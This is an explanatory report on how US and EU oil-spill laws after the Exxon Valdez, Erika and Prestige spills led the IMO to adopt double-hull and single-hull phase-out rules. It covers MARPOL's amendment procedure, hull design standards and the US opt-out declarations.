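# How US and EU oil-spill laws changed global tanker rules, and whether frontier AI rules could do the same

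## Who sets the rules for oil tankers, and what can one country do alone?

Oil tankers carry crude oil and fuel between countries, and most have ties to several countries. A tanker may be built in one country, registered in a second, owned by a company in a third, and loaded and unloaded in dozens more. Each of those governments has some authority over the ship, but none fully controls it.

Governments mostly set the rules for oil tankers together, through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that adopts world rules for shipping. Three times, though, one government or bloc acted first. After the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the United States wrote its own hull rules for tankers using its ports. The European Union threatened and then passed its own rules after the Erika sank off France in 1999, and did so again after the Prestige sank off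 Spain in 2002. The IMO tightened the world rule within three years of each spill. People who want international standards for the most capable AI models now wonder whether a law made in Brussels or Washington could lead to world rules in the same way.

### Flag, port and coast

The flag state, the country where the owner registers a ship, has the main duty to regulate it. The flag state certifies that the ship meets international standards and punishes the ship's offences in international waters. But owners choose where to register, and some governments supervise their ships badly. In the mid-1990s the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, reported that a growing number of owners were registering ships in countries that did not meet their obligations as flag states.

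A port state, the country whose port a ship enters, may inspect the ship, detain it until the owner repairs defects, and set conditions of entry, though lawyers disagree about how far those conditions may go. A coastal state, whose waters the ship only passes through, has narrower powers. It can act against pollution in its own waters, and a 1969 convention lets governments intervene even on the high seas when a damaged foreign ship threatens to cause a grave oil spill. But under the law of the sea, it cannot make a passing foreign ship meet national construction standards stricter than the international ones.

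Port state control is the inspection of foreign ships in port. IMO's *Port State Control* calls it a "second line of defence" behind the flag state. The inspector first checks the ship's certificates and other papers, then inspects in more detail if there are clear grounds to think that the ship does not match its papers or that the crew do not know essential procedures. The port state may then detain the ship. If a seriously defective ship threatens the marine environment, the port state may let it leave only for the nearest suitable repair yard.

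Ships visit many ports on one voyage, so neighbouring countries share the work of inspecting them. The oldest regional agreement still running is the Paris MOU (1982), a memorandum of understanding in which maritime authorities promise to check foreign ships "without discrimination as to flag". Each authority originally aimed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports in a year. Members now work towards a shared regional inspection commitment and must inspect every ship that a risk scoring system puts in the top priority class. According to the Paris MOU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*, 27 authorities take part, covering Canada and most of coastal Europe, with Russia suspended.

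The agreement also led owners of substandard ships to move them to places with laxer ports, including the Mediterranean, the Black Sea, West Africa and Latin America, according to the Dutch magazine SWZ Maritime. With the IMO's encouragement, those regions set up their own inspection agreements from 1992 onward. There are now nine such agreements, and the US Coast Guard runs a separate system. Strict ports can make shipping safer in one region while sending the worst ships elsewhere, which is one reason governments that care about oil spills also want a rule that applies everywhere.

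### How the IMO changes a rule

The IMO has existed since 1958 and oversees more than 50 international agreements. Its member states meet in an Assembly, a Council and four specialist committees, one of which, the Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC), deals with pollution. The MEPC's main instrument is MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, which governments agreed in 1973 and modified in 1978. Annex I of MARPOL covers oil. Countries that have joined MARPOL register more than 99 percent of the world's merchant tonnage, so a change to Annex I applies to nearly every tanker. The IMO cannot enforce these rules itself, so enforcement falls first to flag states, with port states as a second check.

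Treaties are usually slow to change because each government has to accept each amendment. The IMO's older conventions required two thirds of the member countries to accept an amendment before it took effect. IMO's *Conventions*, a guide to the agency's treaty-making, reports that none of the amendments to the main ship safety convention of 1960 adopted between 1966 and 1973 gathered enough acceptances. The drafters of MARPOL therefore used tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object beforehand. A government that does nothing counts as accepting it.

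Article 16 of MARPOL sets out the steps for amending the convention, and the amendment that the IMO adopted after the Erika spill went through all of them. South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* (1986), which Acts Online reproduces, has the whole convention attached.

Any country that has joined MARPOL can propose a change to it. The IMO's Secretary-General must circulate the text to all members at least six months before the committee considers it. After the Erika sank in December 1999, member states proposed retiring single-hull tankers sooner than the existing timetable required.

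At its 45th session, in October 2000, the MEPC approved a working group's report on the draft amendments. Approval settles the draft and sends it on, but it isn't binding. The committee also brought its next session forward to April 2001 to save time, the shipping news publisher MarineLink reported.

*Adoption.* The committee adopted the amendment at its 46th session, on 27 April 2001. Adoption requires a two-thirds majority of the MARPOL countries present and voting, but the committee often avoids a vote. It adopted the later amendment that followed the Prestige spill by consensus, according to the IMO's report of that session.

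Under tacit acceptance, the committee then sets a date, at least ten months away, on which the amendment will count as accepted unless enough countries object first. It is blocked if the objectors include one third of the MARPOL countries, or countries whose fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage. For the Erika amendment, the IMO set the date at 1 March 2002.

*Entry into force.* Six months after acceptance the amendment becomes binding, in this case on 1 September 2002. An account of the session on AustLII, an Australian legal database, described that as the earliest date MARPOL allowed. (The IMO's own short history, *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers*, gives 1 September 2003, a year later than the resolution.)

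The MEPC used the minimum of sixteen months (ten plus six) for all three tanker amendments: March 1992 to July 1993, April 2001 to September 2002, and December 2003 to April 2005. Once the committee had agreed, almost no further delay was possible. The IMO had received no objections to a related amendment on inspecting older tankers by its September 2003 deadline, according to *Amendments To Annex I (Condition Assessment Scheme)*, an entry in a University of Oregon treaty database.

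Blocking an amendment takes a large coalition, but a single country can still opt out of one. At any time before an amendment to a MARPOL annex enters into force, a government may declare that the change will not bind it without its express approval. The United States did this on 12 February 2002, seventeen days before the acceptance date. MarineLink reported that the US embassy in London deposited a declaration with the IMO citing technical differences between the revised timetable and American law. A country that opts out is treated as a non-party for that amendment only. It remains bound by the rest of MARPOL, and the other parties go ahead with the amendment.

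Under Article 16, changes to the structure of ships apply only to ships ordered after the changes take effect, unless an amendment expressly provides otherwise. The IMO therefore had to make an express exception to force existing single-hull tankers out of service.

### The hulls in question

A single-hull tanker has one layer of steel between the cargo and the sea. If a rock tears the bottom open, oil runs out until its pressure in the tank falls to that of the water outside. A double bottom adds a second layer beneath the cargo, which helps if the ship runs aground but does little if another ship hits its side. A double hull protects the sides too, along the full length of the cargo tanks. The space between the two layers may hold ballast water, which steadies the ship when it sails without cargo, but not cargo or fuel oil.

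The size of that space determines how deep a gash the ship can take before it leaks. In the 1992 amendment, the IMO set the minimum width at the sides, in metres, as 0.5 plus the ship's deadweight (dwt, the weight it can carry in tons) divided by 20,000, with a floor of 1 metre and a ceiling of 2. A tanker of 20,000 dwt needs 1.5 metres, and every tanker of 30,000 dwt or more needs 2. The minimum gap under the cargo is one fifteenth of the ship's breadth, with the same limits. Tankers below 5,000 dwt face lighter requirements.

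The mid-deck tanker protects its bottom in another way. It has double sides but only a single bottom, and a horizontal deck splits the cargo tanks into an upper and a lower part. The lower part is shallow enough that the oil in it presses down on the bottom plating less hard than the sea presses up. If the bottom tears, water pushes in and holds most of the oil in place. The IMO's condition for the design is:

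1.1 × h × ρ(oil) × g + 100p ≤ d × ρ(sea) × g

Here h is the height in metres of the oil resting on the bottom plating, ρ is density in tons per cubic metre, g is gravity (9.81), p is the highest vapour pressure, in bars, that the tank's valves allow, and d is the smallest depth at which the ship will float in operation. The factor 1.1 is a safety margin. Both sides are in kilopascals.

Take a tanker that always sits at least 15 metres deep, carrying crude of density 0.9 with a valve setting of 0.2 bar. Seawater of density 1.025 pushes up on the bottom with about 151 kilopascals, so the condition allows roughly 13.5 metres of oil above the plating. In a single-hull ship of the same draught, 22 metres of oil would alone press down with about 194 kilopascals, and a good deal of it would escape through a hole in the bottom. The 1992 rule accepted the mid-deck as an alternative to the double hull,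 despite American reservations reported in the Oil and Gas Journal article *IMO group approves enhanced design rules for tankers*.

How quickly any of these designs spreads depends on how long the old ships last. A tanker usually works for about 25 years, and some last 30. The first IMO timetable for existing ships used those two ages as its limits, so most owners had to give up a ship at about the time they would have scrapped it anyway. A rule for new ships alone would have left single hulls at sea for a generation, and most later disputes were over how much sooner they had to go. The IMO said it moved gradually because shipyards could convert or replace only so many tankers a year, and doing it all at once would cause "immense disruption to world trade and industry".

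### Acting alone

Unilateral action here means a rule that one state, or the EU, applies to foreign ships or firms without waiting for international agreement. A flag state gains little from acting alone, since a strict rule binds only the ships on its own register, and their owners can move them to another. A coastal state has almost no power over a ship that does not stop. A port state has more leverage because the owner wants to deliver oil there.

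Port state control enforces international rules on ships in port, while unilateral action imposes a country's own rules on them. Inspectors under the Paris MOU, for example, check ships against rules that governments have already agreed at the International Maritime Organization (IMO). The United States acted unilaterally in August 1990, when it passed the Oil Pollution Act and required double hulls that no IMO rule yet demanded. The American delegation did not propose an international version to the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee until that November.

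The EU counts as a single actor here even though it is not a member of the IMO, where its member states hold the seats and votes. An EU regulation binds all of them directly, so a tanker that the regulation bars from Rotterdam is also barred from Marseille and Piraeus. The members also worked as a bloc inside the IMO. After the Prestige sank, the IMO's records show, all 15 member states of the time and the European Commission, the EU's executive, submitted one joint proposal. The Secretary-General circulated it on 10 April 2003, and the MEPC debated and rewrote it in July and adopted the result on 4 December as *Resolution MEPC.111(50)* (2003).

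In March 2000, before the IMO settled on a new timetable, the European Commission proposed a law in response to the Erika oil spill. The European Union (2002) passed that law after the IMO had acted, and its preamble cites the IMO amendment of April 2001.

| Spill | US or EU law | IMO amendment adopted | IMO amendment in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon Valdez, March 1989 | August 1990 (US) | 6 March 1992 | 6 July 1993 |
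| Erika, December 1999 | February 2002 (EU) | 27 April 2001 | 1 September 2002 |
| Prestige, November 2002 | July 2003 (EU) | 4 December 2003 | 5 April 2005 |

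## What did the United States require after Exxon Valdez, and what did the IMO adopt?

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon spent around $2 billion on the clean-up. Amoco had paid only $85 million after the Amoco Cadiz spilled about six and a half times as much oil off France in 1978, according to *Oil Tankers & Pollution Laws* (Archer 1996), a study for the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies. An Alaska state commission concluded that years of fairly uneventful tanker traffic had made companies and regulators complacent.

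Congress had been trying to pass an oil spill law for about fifteen years, but the House and Senate had never agreed on one. Eight days before the grounding, Walter Jones, a congressman from North Carolina, had introduced the bill that became the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA 90). The House passed it in November 1989 by 375 to 5, and the Senate passed its own version by voice vote. Early in 1990 another tanker carrying Alaskan crude spilled oil off California, which helped the bill's supporters. The Senate approved the final text by 99 to 0 on 2 August 1990, and the House followed by 360 to 0 two days later. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August, almost seventeen months after the grounding.

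In 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, pointed out that clean-up crews recover only a small share of the oil from a big spill, and it urged Congress to put prevention first. Congress did so partly through requirements for ship design. According to the National Academies, this was the first time Congress had effectively accepted that ships would keep having accidents and had tried to limit how much oil each accident released.

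### The double-hull rule in section 4115

Section 4115 of the Act applies to any vessel, whatever its flag, that carries oil in bulk or was built or adapted to carry it. It covers all waters under US jurisdiction, including the exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The US definition of oil includes vegetable oil and animal fat. When shippers complained, the Coast Guard replied that only Congress could change the definition.

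The Act required a double hull on any ship whose building contract was signed on or after 30 June 1990, or that was due for delivery on or after 1 January 1994. The June date fell seven weeks before the President signed the Act, so owners could not escape the rule by rushing to order single-hull ships while the bill awaited its final votes. The same dates applied to contracts for major conversions.

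Existing ships could keep operating in American waters until they reached an age limit. Congress set the limits by size in gross tons, a measure of a ship's internal volume, and lowered them over time. Ships with a double bottom or double sides had five more years than ships with a plain single hull, and the table shows their figures in brackets. The table draws on the text of the Act as reprinted in the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), a review Congress requested.

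| Size in gross tons | Age limit from January 1995 | From January 2000 | From January 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 to 14,999 | 40 (45) | 35 (40) | 25 (30) |
| 15,000 to 29,999 | 40 (45) | 30 (35) | 25 (30) |
| 30,000 and over | 28 (33) | 23 (28) | 23 (28) |

Between 1995 and 2000 the age limits fell by one or two years each January. After that, the limit for the middle group kept falling by a year each January, while the limit for the smallest ships stayed the same until 2005 and then dropped by ten years at once. No single-hull ship of 5,000 gross tons or more could operate after 1 January 2010, and no ship with only a double bottom or double sides could after 1 January 2015. Tankers unloading well offshore were exempt until 2015. Vessels under 5,000 gross tons also had until 2015, and they could use another "double containment system" in place of a double hull if the government judged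 it as effective.

The final dates mattered most for fairly new ships. A single-hull tanker of 50,000 gross tons delivered in July 1975 had to leave American waters in July 1999, when it turned 24, that year's age limit. An identical ship delivered in July 1989 would not have reached the age limit until 2012, but it had to leave in 2010, at age 20, because of the final date.

Archer estimated that in 1990 only about 600 of the world's 3,000 tankers had even partial double bottoms, and that none of the largest crude carriers had a full double hull. A double hull raised the price of a very large crude carrier built in Japan from about $85 million to $100 million. Congress also told the Coast Guard to write interim rules within twelve months to reduce spills from single-hull ships still trading. The Coast Guard issued the last of those rules in January 1997, more than five years late.

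The Act also put pressure on owners through liability. Before 1990, federal law capped a shipowner's liability for a spill at $150 per gross ton. OPA 90 raised the cap for ships above 3,000 gross tons to the greater of $1,200 per ton or $10 million, so the cap for a tanker of 100,000 gross tons rose from $15 million to $120 million. (Congress changed the limits again in 2006, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *New Oil Pollution Limits of Liability for Vessels* (2006).) Owners worried more about losing the cap altogether, which happened if the spill resulted from gross negligence or from breaking a federal safety, construction or operating rule. Industry analysts quoted by Archer thought almost every spill would involve breaking such a rule. The Act also left the states free to set their own liability laws, and 17 of the 24 coastal states already had unlimited liability. Shell suspended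 its own shipments to the US mainland, and the Danish company Maersk withdrew its crude and fuel oil tankers. Conoco responded by building double-hull ships.

### The American proposal and the 1992 rules

Section 4115 required double hulls but did not specify how much space there had to be between the two layers of steel, so the Coast Guard had to decide. It explained in *Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (1995) that foreign ships brought in much of America's oil, so any American hull standard would affect shipping around the world. It therefore worked on an international standard while writing its own.

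In November 1990, three months after the Act became law, the United States proposed an international double-hull requirement at the 30th session of the MEPC. The committee approved a draft for circulation in July 1991, and a working group revised it that November. On 6 March 1992, sixteen months after the US proposal, the committee adopted Regulation 13F for new tankers and Regulation 13G for existing ones at its 32nd session. The rules entered into force on 6 July 1993.

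The Coast Guard published interim hull standards in August 1992, five months after the MEPC adopted the international rules, and made them final in 1995. The dimensions matched those in Regulation 13F, so although Congress had started the process, American shipbuilders built to measurements that the IMO's members had agreed on.

Regulation 13F applies to new tankers of 600 dwt and above. A tanker counts as new if the owner signed the building contract on or after 6 July 1993 or took delivery on or after 6 July 1996. A date between these two applies to ships built without a contract. New tankers of 5,000 dwt and above need a double hull or an approved alternative. Those between 600 and 5,000 dwt need a double bottom at least 0.76 metres deep and, unless they also have protected sides, cargo tanks of no more than 700 cubic metres each.

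Regulation 13G covers existing crude oil tankers of 20,000 dwt and above, and tankers of 30,000 dwt and above that carry refined products. From July 1995 they had to undergo stricter inspections and keep a file on board recording the condition of the hull, including measurements of how far the steel had worn. They also had to meet the new hull standard, in practice by conversion or retirement, at an age that depended on their design:

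- *Tankers built to the stricter design rules of 1978.* These ships already had ballast tanks placed to protect part of the hull, and they could trade for 30 years.

- *Older designs.* These could trade for 25 years, or for 30 if the owner kept oil out of spaces covering at least 30 percent of the sides or of the bottom. The owner could also gain the extra five years by filling the tanks less, so that if the bottom tore, the sea would push in harder than the oil pushed out.

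The table compares OPA 90 with the text of the International Maritime Organization's *Resolution MEPC.52(32)* (1992).

| | OPA 90, section 4115 | IMO Regulations 13F and 13G |
|---|---|---|
| New ships: contract date | 30 June 1990 | 6 July 1993 |
| New ships: delivery date | 1 January 1994 | 6 July 1996 |
| Smallest new ship covered | No minimum | 600 dwt |
| Smallest existing ship covered | No minimum | 20,000 dwt (crude), 30,000 dwt (products) |
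| Alternatives to a double hull on larger ships | None | Mid-deck, or another design that the MEPC approves as equally protective |
| First retirements of existing ships | January 1995 | July 1995 |
| Retirement age | 23 to 45 years, by size and hull type | 25 or 30 years |
| Final date for all single hulls | 2010, or 2015 with a double bottom or double sides | None, but the last would reach 30 in the 2020s |

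For most large tankers, the American deadlines came much earlier. The tanker delivered in July 1975 had to leave American waters in July 1999 but could trade elsewhere until July 2000, or until July 2005 with the extra protection. The one delivered in 1989 could trade elsewhere until 2019, nine years after it had to leave American waters.

The IMO rule was stricter than the Act for small old ships, because the Act gave them so much time at the start. A single-hull tanker of 20,000 gross tons (roughly 35,000 dwt) delivered in July 1960 could work in American waters until January 1997, but the IMO rule would have retired it in July 1995. Popko and Shapiro, two Coast Guard staff members who worked on the American regulations, estimated in *Double Hull Update* (1992) that about 40 US tankers would need a double hull sooner under the IMO rule than under American law.

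### The argument over the mid-deck

Tanker owners' organisations had proposed the mid-deck design to Congress and the Coast Guard, and both had rejected it. The design relies on water pressure instead of a second bottom. The United States also opposed it at the IMO from July 1991. The American delegation argued that the MEPC should accept an alternative only after someone had proved that it worked, and no yard had yet started building a mid-deck tanker.

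The IMO agreed to commission a study comparing how much oil mid-deck and double-hull tankers would lose in accidents, and the Coast Guard joined the steering committee. The committee concluded that the two designs were equivalent in total oil outflow. The United States reserved its position on that finding, in the committee and again when the MEPC met to vote.

Much of the disagreement was about what to measure. In an invented example, a hundred double-hull tankers and a hundred mid-deck tankers run aground on the same rocks. Eighty of the double hulls lose nothing, because the rock tears only the outer hull, and the other twenty lose 1,000 tons each. Every mid-deck tanker loses 200 tons before water pressure stops the leak. Both designs spill 20,000 tons in total, but the double hulls have twenty spills and the mid-decks have a hundred. The IMO's study compared total outflow. The Coast Guard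 started its own research project, which would also estimate how often each design lost no oil.

A government that wants the fewest spills has reason to prefer the double hull, while one that mainly fears a rare, enormous spill might reasonably prefer the mid-deck. Archer reported that critics of the double hull argued it might lose more oil than a single hull in a serious accident at speed. The American demand for proof was also reasonable, though a little one-sided, since double hulls made up only 4 percent of the world's tankers in 1990, according to the National Research Council, and some of the early ones had design faults.

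Section 4115 allows only double hulls on ships of 5,000 gross tons or more, so the Coast Guard could not have admitted a mid-deck tanker of that size to an American port without a new act of Congress. Congress had asked the Coast Guard to report on whether any other design protected the sea equally well. In December 1992 the Coast Guard reported that it had not found one that matched the double hull at preventing spills from groundings, and it recommended leaving the law as it was. It also acknowledged that the methods for comparing designs had shortcomings. The United States kept working with the IMO group that was writing guidelines for judging alternatives.

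### Why the United States opted out

Rear Admiral Gene Henn led the American delegation at the March 1992 session. According to Popko and Shapiro, he said the United States fully supported the principles of both regulations because they were the same as those in OPA 90. His delegation nevertheless reserved its position when the committee adopted the regulations.

That reservation did not exempt the United States from the rules, because under tacit acceptance a government that does nothing becomes bound. On 23 December 1992, two weeks before the acceptance date, the United States deposited a declaration with the IMO that Regulations 13F and 13G would not enter into force for it without its express approval. The U.S. Coast Guard's two main reasons were that the regulations allowed mid-deck tankers as an alternative and that their phase-out schedules differed from those in US law. Without the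 declaration, the United States would have been party to a treaty that accepted mid-deck tankers while its own statute barred them.

The faster timetable that the IMO adopted in April 2001, after the Erika spill, raised the same problem. The Coast Guard held a public meeting in September 2001 before deciding how to respond. Everyone who attended wanted to keep the American phase-out schedule, as did nine of the ten people and organisations that wrote in. Many American owners had a commercial reason to agree, because replacing their ships early would have been expensive. Federal law reserves trade between US ports for ships built in the United States, which cost far more than foreign ones.

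The United States made its second declaration on 12 February 2002. It covered the revised Regulation 13G, according to the Federal Register (2002), the US government's official journal. The 1992 declaration already covered the original rules, so from then on neither set could bind the United States without its express approval. According to the notice, the United States would opt out of the amendment without objecting to it, and OPA 90 was still the stricter law.

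In December 2003 the IMO shortened its timetable again and added Regulation 13H, which restricted single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil. The United States declared in 2004 that it would not be bound by these changes either. FreightWaves' *Coast Guard tells IMO U.S. must approve MARPOL regulations* reported that the IMO's dates were now closer to the American ones, but differences remained. The international rule was now stricter for some American ships. The U.S. Coast Guard's *MOC Policy Letter No. 04-11 Rev. 1* (2005) warned owners that foreign ports might refuse single-hull ships that were still legal in the United States.

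The policy letter explained how the American and IMO retirement timetables applied to American ships. An owner whose ship carried oil only between US ports could ask for a certificate showing the later American date, with a note that the United States had not accepted the IMO rule. A ship carrying oil to or from foreign ports had to show the international date. A tanker past its international retirement date could still go abroad for repairs if the owner emptied its cargo tanks, cleared them of gas and temporarily exchanged its papers for those of a non-tanker. In American ports, foreign tankers had to meet only the American phase-out dates, because the Coast Guard had no power to enforce the IMO's.

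The United States, which had proposed an international double-hull rule in 1990, was therefore not bound by the one the IMO adopted, though it remained a party to MARPOL. On 25 January 2005 it made the same declaration about Regulations 19, 20 and 21 of the revised Annex I, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (2006). These are the three hull regulations under new numbers. The United States does not appear to have approved them since, so it still seems not to be bound by them.

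The American and international rules now differ little in practice. The American deadlines for existing ships passed in 2015, and nearly every tanker in international trade now has a double hull. The main remaining difference is that a new mid-deck tanker can meet every international hull standard and still be barred from delivering oil to an American port.

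## What did the European Union do after the Erika and Prestige spills, and how did the IMO respond?

Under the 1992 rules, some single-hull tankers could have kept trading until 2026. The European Union tried twice to retire them sooner. After the Erika spill, the European Commission proposed an EU law with much earlier phase-out dates, the IMO agreed on a faster worldwide timetable, and the EU rewrote its law to match. After the Prestige spill, the EU put its own law into force while the IMO was still discussing the same proposals.

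### The Erika and the Commission's proposal

The Erika, a single-hull tanker registered in Malta, broke in two in a storm on 12 December 1999, about 70 miles south of Brest. It was carrying about 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil from Dunkirk to Italy. Roughly 20,000 tonnes spilled, and much of it washed up on the coast of Brittany.

On 21 March 2000 the Commission proposed three laws in response. The first would tighten the inspection of ships in port, and the second would tighten the supervision of classification societies, the private companies that survey ships on behalf of flag states. The third would retire single-hull tankers early, and would cover every tanker registered in an EU country and every tanker that entered an EU port, whatever its flag.

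The negotiators in Brussels and at the IMO sorted existing single-hull tankers into three categories, which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 417/2002* (2002) defines:

- *Category 1.* Large tankers without the protected ballast tanks that the 1978 design rules called for. "Large" means at least 20,000 dwt for ships carrying crude oil or heavy products, and at least 30,000 dwt for the rest. Shipyards built most of them before 1982.

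- *Category 2.* Tankers of the same size that do have protected ballast tanks, mostly built between 1982 and 1996.

- *Category 3.* Smaller tankers, from 5,000 dwt up to those limits.

The Commission wanted to phase out Category 1 ships at 23 years of age and no later than 2005, Category 2 ships at 28 years and no later than 2010, and Category 3 ships at 25 or 30 years and no later than 2015. These limits resembled those in OPA 90 for the largest tankers. The Commission also wanted Category 3 to include ships as small as 600 dwt.

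Shipowners objected loudly to the Commission's plan. *Voicing to the regional, loyal to the international* (Minas, 2010) traces the reaction of Greek owners through the trade press. Epaminondas Embiricos, head of the Greek Shipping Co-operation Committee, argued that the Commission had no technical case and wanted to appease public opinion. He also warned that the plan would cause oil shortages in Europe and push tankers into the Far Eastern trade. Owners had already planned their orders around the IMO's 1992 dates, and they wanted any change to come from the IMO.

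### The IMO's first faster timetable

In October 2000 the MEPC approved a draft with two alternatives, according to Marine Link's *World Single Hull Tanker Phase-Out Is Coming* (2000). Under both, Category 1 ships would be phased out between 2003 and 2007. They differed on the deadline for the newest ships, which was 2015 under one and 2017 under the other. Intertanko, the association of independent tanker owners, helped shape the compromise.

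A Japanese transport ministry study, summarised by Marine Link, helps to explain why the newest ships caused the most trouble. Most Category 1 tankers were already 23 or 24 years old in 1999, so owners would soon have scrapped many of them under the existing rules. But most Category 2 tankers would be only 17 or 18 in 2010, and the youngest only 14 or 15. Many of these younger ships were very large crude carriers. The ministry estimated that the proposals might make owners order 30 million dwt of replacement ships in 2003 and another 80 million in 2008 or 2010, compared with a world fleet of roughly 330 million.

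In April 2001 the MEPC set 2007 as the final year for Category 1 tankers and 2015 for Categories 2 and 3. IMO's *Amendments to the Annex of the Protocol of 1978* sets each ship's retirement year by its year of delivery, which gives most ships a working life of 26 to 30 years. Category 1 ships more than 25 years old still had to meet the 1992 conditions on protected spaces or smaller cargoes. Category 1 ships trading after their delivery anniversary in 2005, and Category 2 ships trading after theirs in 2010, also had to pass the Condition Assessment Scheme, a detailed survey of the hull's structure.

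A flag state could still let some Category 2 and 3 ships operate until 2017 or until they turned 25, whichever came first. Ships with a full double bottom or full double sides could operate until they turned 25, with no final calendar date. In exchange, any port state could refuse entry to a ship using either extension, and the Commission immediately announced that the EU would do so.

The IMO gave the Commission much of what it had asked for. The Commission wanted to move the final phase-out date for Category 2 ships from 2026 to 2010, and the IMO moved it to 2015. For Category 1 ships, the final date under the 1992 rules was 2012. The Commission asked for 2005, and the IMO agreed to 2007.

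### An EU law rewritten to match

The EU's own proposal needed approval from both the elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member governments meet. In August 2001 the Council rewrote the text to follow the IMO's resolution, according to the European Parliament's *Maritime safety* (2001), a summary of the bill's progress. The new text raised the minimum size of ship covered to 5,000 dwt, although the Parliament had wanted 3,000. In December the Parliament approved the Council's version without amendment because two years had already passed since the wreck.

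By the time Regulation 417/2002 became law on 18 February 2002, the separate European timetable that owners had feared no longer existed. The regulation's table of retirement years was identical to the IMO's, and it applied from 1 September 2002, the day the IMO amendment entered into force. Its one real addition closed EU ports after 2015 to ships that another flag state had allowed to continue operating. The IMO text expressly permitted such closures.

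The Parliament and the Council said they were satisfied, particularly because the compromise applied worldwide. But the Commission later complained, in the explanatory memorandum to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), that negotiators had "watered down considerably" what it had proposed.

### The Prestige

On 13 November 2002, ten weeks after the EU law began to apply, the Prestige started to list in a storm off Galicia, in north-west Spain. The single-hull tanker, registered in the Bahamas, was carrying 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Its master asked for a port of refuge, but the Spanish authorities refused and ordered the ship away from the coast. It broke up and sank on 19 November. About 63,000 tonnes of oil escaped and fouled the Spanish Atlantic coast and parts of France. The shipping industry blamed the Spanish authorities' decision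 for the sinking and the spill.

The Prestige was 26 years old and, like the Erika, a Category 1 tanker. Under the timetable the IMO and the EU had just agreed on, it could have kept trading until March 2005.

An EU port ban could have prevented the Erika's voyage, which was between two EU ports, but the Prestige was sailing from the Baltic to Singapore and had no cargo to deliver in the EU. John Purvis, a British member of the European Parliament, raised this problem in an opinion attached to a report for the European Parliament (2003). He wanted better policing of EU waters, but thought an IMO agreement covering such ships would be best.

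Without waiting for the EU or the IMO, Spain banned single-hull tankers carrying heavy fuel oil, tar or bitumen from its ports and anchorages. It enforced the ban from 1 January 2003, with fines of up to €3 million. France and Portugal apparently followed, according to *Post-Prestige* (2003), a briefing by the shipping insurer Steamship Mutual, and Spain and France also turned such ships away from waters beyond their territorial seas.

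### The EU legislates first

On 6 December 2002 the EU's transport ministers asked for a faster phase-out of single-hull tankers. Two weeks later the Commission proposed one, mostly returning to the dates it had proposed in March 2000. Under the new proposal, all single-hull tankers over 15 years old, including Category 3 ships, would also have to pass the Condition Assessment Scheme from 2005.

The new element was a ban on carrying heavy oil in single-hull tankers to or from EU ports. Heavy oil barely evaporates or disperses, so a spill stays in slicks and does lasting damage when it reaches land. It is also cheap and unlikely to catch fire or explode. The Commission observed that owners therefore tended to put it in their oldest ships, as with the Erika and the Prestige. The ban would affect about 35 million tonnes of heavy fuel oil entering EU ports each year, 28 million tonnes leaving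 them, and about 70 million tonnes of imported heavy crude, out of a total seaborne oil trade through those ports of around 800 million tonnes.

The Commission also had to show that Europe would not run short of ships. In a January 2003 study, it calculated that applying its timetable worldwide would retire 38.6 million dwt of Category 1 tankers that year, compared with 2.1 million under the existing rules. Shipyards were due to deliver 29.7 million dwt of new tankers that year, and the Parliament's transport committee thought spare capacity in the existing fleet could cover the gap of about 9 million.

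Members of the Parliament disagreed about how the IMO would react. Purvis thought it unclear whether the IMO could follow the EU, and wanted the Commission to focus on reaching an international agreement. Wilhelm Piecyk, who led the Parliament's work on the law, wanted the EU to legislate and negotiate at the same time, because a common European position had made the IMO move faster before. Piecyk's committee backed the law by 38 votes to none, with one abstention.

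The legislators changed the proposal in several places before passing it:

- *Which crude counts as heavy.* The Commission's definition would have caught crude oils with a grade below 30 on the American Petroleum Institute's scale, where a lower number means a denser oil. Purvis's committee preferred 22, and EU oil producers wanted 17.5, which would have left out most North Sea crude. The final text used a density above 900 kilograms per cubic metre, equivalent to a grade of about 25.7.

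- *Small tankers.* Ships between 600 and 5,000 dwt had until 2008 to stop carrying heavy oil in single hulls. Only 151 of the world's 3,512 tankers below 5,000 dwt had double hulls, and islands and coastal towns depended on such ships for supplies.

- *Winter in the Baltic.* Tankers with double bottoms and hulls strengthened against ice could carry heavy oil in their centre tanks for two more years, mainly for Finland's sake.

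- *Category 3 ships.* Here the law became stricter than the proposal, and the final date moved from 2015 to 2010.

- *Ships with partial protection.* Category 2 and 3 tankers with a full double bottom or full double sides could continue until 2015 or the age of 25, whichever came first.

The European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EC) No 1726/2003* on 22 July 2003, and it entered into force on 21 October. From that day, single-hull tankers of 5,000 dwt and above could not carry heavy oil into or out of EU ports. The regulation also banned Category 1 tankers more than 23 years old from those ports, whatever they carried.

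The new timetable was as strict as the American one for Category 1 ships, but OPA 90 was still stricter for many newer ships. A large tanker with a plain single hull, delivered in July 1984, had to leave American waters in July 2007 but could use EU ports until July 2010. An official summary, the European Parliament's *Double hull or equivalent design requirements for oil tankers* (2003), nevertheless described the new timetable as just as strict as the American one.

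### The IMO's protest

On 23 October 2003, two days after the regulation took effect, IMO Secretary-General William O'Neil publicly objected to it. Marine Link's *EU Single-Hull Phase-Out Elicits IMO Scorn* (2003) reported that he was disappointed for two reasons. The EU had not decided the matter through the IMO, even though EU members had been satisfied with the IMO's response to the Erika spill. The IMO had also already agreed to a "fast-track" approach, with a special session of the MEPC in December to consider what the EU wanted.

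The first complaint was only partly fair, because the 15 member states and the Commission had sent their plan to the IMO in April, six months before their own law took effect. The second is harder to answer, because the EU's legislators knew about the December session, which they welcomed in the regulation's preamble, and went ahead anyway.

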